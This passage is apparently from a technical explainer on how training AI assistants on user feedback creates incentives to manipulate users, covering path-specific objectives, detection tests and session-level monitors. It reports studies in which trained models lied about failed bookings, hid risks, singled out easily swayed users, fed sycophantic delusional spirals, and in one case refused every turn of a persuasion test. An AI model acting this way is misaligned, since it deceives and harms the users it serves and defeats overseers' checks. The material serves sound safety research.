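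To recover some of this foresight, *MONA* adds a second reward, called non-myopic approval, which is an overseer's estimate of how much an action has improved future prospects. The overseer could approve of an explanation because it will help the user later, and give no approval for flattery. A plan that the overseer does not understand earns no extra approval, so the agent has no reason to pursue it.

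IterPO has almost the same form, since it also trains one answer at a time on an estimate of the future. But an overseer's estimate reflects what the overseer thinks is good, whereas IterPO's Q reflects whatever led to reward in the logs. If a developer saved money by replacing the overseer with a model trained on outcomes, the assistant would again have an incentive to make users rely on it.

### Training on user feedback in 2024

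The best-known experiment on this incentive in language models used very short conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. Conversations lasted one turn in two environments, about therapy and politics, and two turns in two others. Each round of training used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

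In action-advice, one of the two-turn environments, a user asked whether to try something risky, such as online gambling. A simulator then decided from the conversation whether the user had done it. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that these rewards for harmful choices are unrealistic, but the environment clearly shows the model's incentive to raise its rating by using its first answer to change what the user does next.

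In the other, booking-assistance, the model tried to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed and the user could not see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as though nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

The researchers then made only some therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them harmfully while behaving well with the rest. In most of these tests, the model could identify gameable users from a description of their character. In one variant, both kinds of users began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by their replies. Using those replies, the trained model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with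 others.

Using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data helped in some cases. In the booking-assistance task, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the assistant instead learned to steer users away from booking. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

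A path-specific objective would help with only some of these problems. In action-advice, the developer could treat the user's inclination to take the risk as delicate state, and the assistant would then gain nothing by changing it. In booking-assistance, the result depends on how the developer classifies the user's belief that she has a ticket. If it counts as part of her understanding, the assistant is still rewarded for lying, so the developer would need a reward that checks whether the booking exists. In the therapy conversations, a gameable user already wants to hear that his plan is a good one, and he gives a high rating as soon as he hears it. The assistant does not need to change him to get that rating, so an objective that holds his state fixed would still reward harmful encouragement.

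Williams and colleagues also tried sessions of up to 10 turns. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two turns. They blamed their training method and expected manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improved.

### Longer sessions since 2024

Those methods have improved. Qian and colleagues found that training on example conversations first kept reinforcement learning from stalling early. Phan and colleagues trained agents on sessions of up to 16 turns, and the agents improved with users who were not in the training sessions. IterPO trains without running long conversations, and its rewards did not collapse over four rounds.

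*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes the gains from multi-turn training mainly to agents getting better at carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, and less to better individual steps. The advantage can shrink or reverse when the agent has fewer turns. For an assistant rewarded for sales, recovering from an error could include finding another approach after the user says no. Inspecting single answers might miss this, because each one could look much like the untrained model's.

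Some of this work optimises engagement directly. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a recommender learns from a model that predicts how users will respond to items. In a simulated loop of 10 turns, the recommender earned more total reward than Qwen3-235B-A22B without this training. The paper describes the user model as a stand-in for a reward, not a reliable predictor of individual people.

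These studies show that training now works at session lengths where it failed in 2024. None of them reruns the booking or advice experiments with longer sessions, so they don't show how much manipulation training would produce at those lengths.

### The closest experiments so far

Apparently nobody has published an experiment that trains a conversational language model on a path-specific objective over several turns. Two related studies measure a listener's state at every turn and use that measurement in the reward.

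In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to deceive less. In one of their four tasks, a seller who knows the true features of a house tries to persuade a buyer to view it. After each message, a language model estimates what the buyer now believes, and the distance between those beliefs and the truth measures the deception. Training over several turns with a penalty based on this measure reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models.

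This reward gives the seller a control incentive over the buyer's beliefs, because making them more accurate increases the reward. That is fine for beliefs about the size of a house, where anyone can say which belief is correct. A developer can't use the same penalty for reliance or political views, because they have no correct value.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses a similar measurement to reward the influence that a path-specific objective would exclude. After each turn, the program privately questions the simulated listener and rewards the persuader for the change in the listener's state. This improved persuasion compared with rewarding only the final outcome, and the skill carried over to listeners that the persuader had not trained with. A developer could use the same private questions to record Z_t in steps 1 and 3 of the path-specific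 procedure.

### Failures and how to detect them

If a developer skips the new runs in step 4 to save compute, and only recomputes the reward on the original transcript with z̄ in place of the user's real reliance, the training can still reward the assistant for increasing that reliance. The user wrote her later messages while her reliance was rising. If she thanks the assistant warmly and sends it more work, those messages will still raise the score of the answer that flattered her.

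A developer can test for this by changing the simulator so that flattery raises reliance twice as much, then scoring the same answer again. If the reference policy never flatters, the score should stay the same, because the procedure replaces the user's real reliance. If the score rises, it still includes some of the excluded influence.

The full procedure can also leak when the simulated user is based on a language model. The program may set her reliance to 2, but she still reads the flattering answer and may respond as a flattered person would. To detect this, the developer can replace the flattery with a neutral sentence, keep the rest of the answer and compare the later rewards. If the rewards are lower without the flattery, although her understanding is the same, the text of the flattery is still affecting her replies.

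**A reward model that infers the delicate state from tone.** A reward model trained on real ratings may learn that users who sound deferential give more thumbs-ups. It can then estimate the user's reliance from her tone and ignore z̄, the value the program supplies. The signs are that changing z̄ barely changes the predicted rating, while making her messages sound more deferential raises it.

Training can also use the delicate state outside the reward. Phan and colleagues add a coach that reads the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, then advises how the agent could have answered better. A second loss term reinforces the words in the original answer that fit the advice. In one persuasion example, the agent had to argue against mandatory climate disclosure. The coach advised it to acknowledge the value of transparency before questioning whether a legal mandate was necessary.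 Coaching raised the agent's average score across all tasks from 29.5 to 31.1. If a developer corrected only the reward, the user's thoughts and replies would still influence training through the coach.

**The baseline can depend on the current action** if the program estimates z̄ from the user's next reply, or starts the baseline run just after A_t instead of just before it. To check, the developer can take one history, try several answers and compare the average z̄ for each. The averages should be equal apart from random variation. If flattery comes with a higher z̄ than a plain answer, the assistant can raise its score by changing z̄, which was supposed to be fixed.

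The baseline should not depend on the current policy either, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues set. A developer might break this rule by updating the reference policy to the newest version of the assistant after each round. If each update leaves users 0.5 points more reliant than the one before, a baseline that began at 2 rises to 6 after eight rounds, and upsells start to raise the objective even with a session baseline. Recomputing z̄ for the same set of histories after every round would reveal the rise.

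**Refusals by the simulated user.** When Phan and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 as the user in PersuadeGym, it refused on all 672 recorded turns. The program recorded a reward of zero each time, as if the agent had failed to persuade the user. In path-specific training, refusals in the baseline runs could fill z̄ with a default value that doesn't describe any user. Long runs of identical values are a warning sign, and the program should discard those sessions before computing any scores.

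## Testing whether influence still builds up over a session

A path-specific objective removes the reward for influencing a user's delicate state, but the assistant can still influence that state, because good answers change people too. After training, the developer has to measure how far users shift over a session and find out why.

### The recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues saw this in their test. They used a simulated content platform that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the program samples users, with loyal types appearing more often, and a small neural network picks an article for each. The user's interest in that type of article determines the probability of a click, which earns the network a reward of 1. A click also makes that type of user more loyal. Every article a user sees makes her a little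 more interested in its topic.

The program regularly copies the recommenders with the most clicks over those with the fewest. This gives an advantage to recommenders whose users have become loyal and predictable, so the system as a whole tends to narrow people's tastes. With tastes as the delicate state, Farquhar and colleagues recomputed the scores used for copying in three ways:

- With a fixed state, users keep the tastes they started with.
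- With a policy baseline, users have the tastes they would have developed if the platform had shown them random articles.
- With a state baseline, each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in users' tastes compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, and the extra computation was small. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended, since the researchers had classed it as task state.

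But the drift did not stop. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' tastes somewhat, because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows a user the same topic, which speeds up the drift whether or not the recommender has an incentive to cause it. Tastes are therefore not stable in this simulation, but the result does not show how unstable real tastes are, because the simulation assumes that exposure creates interest.

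The experiment also shows why a short test can mislead. Context swapping, the older method that moves recommenders between groups of users, produced little drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift increased.

### Side effects that the reward selects for

Sometimes the most useful message is also the one that shifts the user most. Farquhar and colleagues call the resulting shift an incentivised side effect. In their example, the content a person finds most interesting also radicalises them. A recommender rewarded only for interesting content will choose it, even though radicalising the user brings no reward.

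The same thing can happen with the spreadsheet formula. In the single-answer example, the worked explanation had the highest credited effect. Suppose the reward is the same, but the assistant can also offer a guided walkthrough of every click.

| Answer | Chance of understanding | Chance of undue reliance | Credited effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Worked explanation | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
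| Guided walkthrough | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.18 |

The walkthrough scores higher under the path-specific objective because it teaches slightly more, but it also raises the chance of undue reliance from 0.2 to 0.7. The assistant would make the same choice if reliance had no effect on the rating, so the added reliance is a side effect. A developer can use the same check to tell a side effect from a control incentive.

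There is some evidence from people that useful content and influence go together. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they believed and had a language model argue against it. In their first experiment, with 1,290 participants, confidence in the theory fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale when they told the model to persuade and by 11.6 points when they told it only to inform. Confidence fell by 3.8 points when the model had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments.

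Removing the aim of persuading people therefore made no clear difference, while removing the information made a large one. The comparison could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, and instructing an assistant to inform differs from training it on a path-specific objective. Still, the result suggests that an assistant may change people's beliefs a good deal without aiming to.

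In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, people who had often heard counterarguments shifted about as much as people who had not. This weakens the argument that political beliefs may be stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides. But a state can change and still count as stable, as long as the change does it little harm. Losing confidence in a false theory is not a harm, so the experiment shows only that such beliefs change easily when somebody supplies relevant facts.

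### A model of the loop between reply and answer

Small side effects can add up even if the assistant never reads the user's replies. A conversation also contains a loop, in which the user's reply reflects her changed beliefs and the assistant adapts to that reply. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) isolated this loop in a simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with whatever the user says. Delusional spiralling means becoming very confident in an outlandish belief over long chats with such a chatbot or any other.

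The simulated user wants to know whether a statement is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In the simulation it is true, and she begins with a belief of 50%. She is an ideal Bayesian, so she updates her belief exactly as probability theory requires, but she wrongly assumes that the bot is impartial. Each of the 100 rounds has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion. The probability that she says vaccines are safe equals her current belief that they are.
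2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each supports the truth with probability 0.6.
3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial answer picks one of the two at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic answer reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and invents it if necessary.
4. She updates her belief.

Chandra and colleagues varied π, the probability that a given answer is sycophantic, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They ran 10,000 conversations at each value and counted the users who at some point became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

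Each report multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so she has to hear 12 more misleading reports than correct ones to become that sure. This happens to fewer than 1% of users with an impartial bot and to half of users with a bot that is always sycophantic. The sycophantic bot does not try to convince her of either opinion, and at the start she is equally likely to voice either one. But one supporting report raises her confidence in the opinion she voiced to 60%, so she is more likely to voice it again and hear more in its favour. A second supporting report raises her confidence to 69% and a third to 77%.

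Sycophantic answers also contain made-up claims, which could mislead a user even without a feedback loop. Chandra and colleagues therefore built another bot whose errors don't depend on the user. With probability π, it makes a random claim about the evidence, and otherwise it is impartial. This bot also misled some users, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot did at every π above zero.

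In the model, when π = 1, about 23% of users become sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds with the bot that errs at random, compared with 50% with the sycophantic one. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for the sycophancy of leading models. At π = 0.5, with no limit on conversation length, the figures would be about 9% and 31%. Cutting the link from the user's reply to the bot's answer would prevent roughly half to two-thirds of these spirals.

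They also tested two remedies, separately and together.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| The bot reports only true evidence | Fewer users spiral, but significantly more than with an impartial bot, even at π = 0.1 |
| The user knows that the bot may be sycophantic and estimates how much | Far fewer users spiral, but significantly more than with an impartial bot for π from 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Both | Fewer users spiral than without the warning, but significantly more than with an impartial bot from π = 0.2 |

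A truthful bot can still mislead by choosing which truths to report. When the user states a false claim, an impartial bot reports evidence for it 40% of the time. A truthful sycophantic bot can do so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports the claim, which happens 64% of the time. Warned users did best against very sycophantic bots, because they soon noticed the sycophancy and stopped trusting the bots. They found it harder to detect selectively reported truths than made-up evidence.

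This matters for the choice of baseline, because the bot never plans ahead. Suppose a developer rewards agreeable answers and treats the user's belief as delicate state. A per-turn baseline holds her belief at its current value, so agreeing with it still earns the most reward and the spiral continues. A session baseline that holds her belief at 50% makes both reports equally rewarding, but only if the program also replaces the opinions she voices, since they reveal her real belief.

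Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, it is no surprise that people are too. But their ideal reasoner hears about vaccines only from the bot and treats every report as new, reliable evidence. A stubborn person who ignored half of the reports would reason less well, and a person who asked a doctor would have another source, but either might be safer.

### One message against a full dialogue

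Costello and colleagues' second experiment shows how much a conversation adds to a single message when the model argues against a belief. They randomly assigned 903 people to three groups. One group had a full dialogue with GPT-5.2 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Another received one message, which the model wrote in response to their reasons for believing the theory. The third chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

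| Group | People | Fall in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 336 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | 364 | 11.8 |
| Unrelated chat | 203 | 1.4 |

After adjustment for starting beliefs and the unrelated chat, the single message had 79% of the dialogue's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). So the dialogue was about 27% more effective, though its advantage could be close to zero. The chats in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had a larger advantage over static messages.

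Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, they can attribute the difference to the format, but not to a particular part of it, since the dialogue contained more text as well as more replies. The single message also responded to something the person had written, so it did not completely remove the feedback between person and assistant. About 5% of the dialogue group left before the final rating, compared with less than 1% of the message group, but the results hardly changed when the researchers assumed that these people's beliefs had stayed the same.

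The model in this experiment opposed the belief throughout. The loop could matter much more with a sycophantic assistant, because it follows the user instead.

### Influence in both directions

In Jiang and colleagues' study, debating an opposing chatbot did not clearly influence people more than only reading a statement. Participants who debated moved slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant for either version of the chatbot. The study was small for this purpose, and for the standard chatbot the data fit any difference from about −0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale.

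In 89 of 166 conversations, the gap between the chatbot's position and the person's narrowed mainly because the chatbot moved, and in 36 it narrowed mainly because the person did. An assistant that begins by disagreeing can therefore end up agreeing with the user, which is the starting condition for the loop in Chandra and colleagues' model.

Both people and the model changed stance less often as the conversations went on. This is evidence, but not strong evidence, against a steady build-up of influence. People chose how long to continue beyond the required minimum, so those still writing at turn 21 may differ from those who stopped early. The overall measure also records the size of a change but not its direction, so a person who became more stubborn counts the same as one who was persuaded.

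### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied much longer exchanges in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, and had a language model label each message using a set of 28 codes. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have both written them and stayed longer.

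*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same people's logs to estimate who influenced whom. In its statistical model, a message that endorses a delusion makes later messages more likely to endorse one, and this effect fades over time. The model has four paths, each with its own strength and rate of fading.

| Path | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average contribution |
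|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to her own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The half-life counts turns by the speaker who is being influenced. Strengths and contributions are in log-odds, so an average contribution of 1.09 roughly triples the odds of another delusional message. Users had the strongest immediate effect, but it faded within a couple of turns. The chatbot's effect on itself made the largest contribution, because the chatbot kept following what it had already written. Removing the path from chatbot to user made the model fit the data much worse.

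If these estimates reflect real influence, much of the buildup comes from the assistant rereading its own words, which can happen even if the assistant is never rewarded for changing the user. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one.

The estimates rest on timing, which is not enough to establish cause. Suppose a user's mental state is worsening for other reasons, and she returns to the same theory every evening. Her messages and the chatbot's would both endorse it repeatedly, and each would help to predict the other even if the chatbot had no effect on her. Experiments could settle the matter, but provoking delusions on purpose would be unethical. The 19 people had all come to harm, so the logs also include no one who had similar chats and stayed well, to compare them with.

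Such cases are a small share of ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?* and found that fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. They rated each conversation's potential for harm, and in most cases could not observe whether harm occurred. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm than to others, so an assistant trained on user ratings may learn to produce more such conversations.

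If one in 1,000 ordinary sessions produces a severe case, a developer would need to run about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing one. A test on a few hundred typical users would probably miss the problem, so the test should also include simulated users who are unusually easy to influence.

### A test protocol

A developer can combine these designs to test an assistant trained on a path-specific objective. The test should compare the assistant with the same model trained on the ordinary reward and with the reference policy, first using simulated users and then volunteers working on harmless tasks. The developer could measure users' reliance through their behaviour by planting small, harmless errors in some answers and counting how many each user catches.

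**Responsive and pre-written turns.** Half of the users talk to the assistant as usual. The other half receive answers that the assistant wrote for another user with the same task. These answers contain as much praise and as many offers, but they cannot adapt to the user. If reliance rises more in the first group, the loop between user and assistant may be adding to it.

An answer that ignores the question is also a bad answer, and people rely less on an assistant that seems not to listen, which complicates the test. A third group would help, in which a program rewrites each user's message before the assistant reads it, keeping the question but removing praise, opinions and signs of reliance. The assistant can still help these users, but the rewriting removes most of the part of the loop that runs through the delicate state.

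The developer gives some users information in a single message and gives others the same information over several turns. The content has to be equal because the longer session would otherwise also contain more arguments. The groups have to be large. Costello and colleagues' comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.6 points, so the same chance of detecting the 2.8 points they observed would require more than 900 people per group.

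A shift that grows steadily from turn to turn suggests that influence is building up, while an early jump followed by a flat line does not. The developer should plot each user separately as well as the average, because the average can hide different patterns. In the conversations with GPT-5 that Moore and colleagues recorded, the average shift was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 44 people moved by only 0.04 on average, while another 40 moved by 0.44, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back.

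Asking users about a belief after every message may change their answers, so some users should report it only at the start and the end. Curves from simulated users also need to be checked against curves from real people. In the same study, a language model rated how human-like each conversation and its belief changes looked. Real people scored 80 out of 100 and simulated users based on a Bayesian network scored 81, but a plain language model playing the user scored 65.

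The developer can also test whether the assistant's late messages exploit drift from earlier in the conversation. In the nine-turn example, the assistant made its first unnecessary offer at turn 9. The developer takes a transcript up to the user's ninth message and writes a second version in which she asks for the same things but sounds as independent as she did at the start. The assistant answers both. If it offers the paid plan only in the original version, it is exploiting her reliance. But it might instead warn her to check its work only in that version, which is a helpful response to the same reliance, so the developer has to read the answers and not just count the differences.

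### Telling a faulty objective from an unstable state

None of these comparisons alone shows why reliance rose. To find out, the developer can train the assistant in two simulators that differ only in whether reliance raises users' ratings. An assistant with a control incentive will build more reliance in the simulator where it raises ratings, whereas if reliance is a side effect, it should rise by the same amount in both.

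The first turn gives the cleanest comparison, because the per-turn and session baselines are identical there. The bonus for reliance should be a separate term in the reward. If it multiplied the bonus for understanding, changing the reliance bonus would also change the value of teaching, which could give the assistant a legitimate reason to behave differently.

| Result | What it counts against |
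|---|---|
| At the first turn, the assistant builds more reliance in the simulator where reliance pays | The objective, or the program that computes it |
| It builds the same harmful amount of reliance in both simulators | Only the assumption that reliance is stable |
| Responsive turns build more reliance than pre-written ones, by the same amount in both simulators | Only stability, with the loop making the side effect larger |
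| Late messages exploit drift under a per-turn baseline | The choice of baseline |
| Late messages exploit drift under a session baseline, although the reference policy would not have caused that drift | The objective, or the program that computes it |

With real people, the developer cannot remove the effect that reliance has on ratings. If the path-specific assistant builds less reliance than the ordinary one but more than the reference policy, the developer cannot tell from the human data alone whether the excess over the reference policy is a side effect or comes from a remaining incentive. The simulated comparison is the best available guide, but its reliability depends on how realistic the simulated users are.

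### Limits on the total shift in a session

If the tests show that side effects build up, the developer could limit how much a user may change in one session, like the total budget that Kanwal and Tran propose. This limit applies whatever causes the change, so it can catch harm that the path-specific objective doesn't account for.

A monitor could estimate how far each user has shifted since the first message and hand the conversation to the reference policy once the shift passes the limit. The monitor should operate outside training, because training with it in place would restore the control incentive and could teach the assistant to make users sound more independent than they are.

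Measurement error would make such a monitor raise many false alarms. Suppose the limit is 25 points and the estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 15 points. A user who has really shifted by 10 points has about a 16% chance of crossing the limit at any one check. Over nine checks with independent errors, nearly 80% of such users would cross it at least once. Raising the limit would reduce these false alarms but miss more of the serious cases.

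A limit also blocks good changes. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 23% of those in the dialogue group who initially believed their theory ended up thinking it was false. Someone who went from 90% confidence to below 50% shifted by more than 40 points, so a 25-point limit would have ended that conversation partway through. The developer could exempt shifts in a good direction, but would then have to judge which direction is good, and the path-specific objective was meant to avoid that judgement for delicate states.

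A per-session limit on influence resets with each session. Four conversations that each move a user by 20 points can move her by 80 without reaching a limit of 25. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep a lasting record of how each user's beliefs and reliance respond to the assistant, and someone could also use that record to manipulate users.
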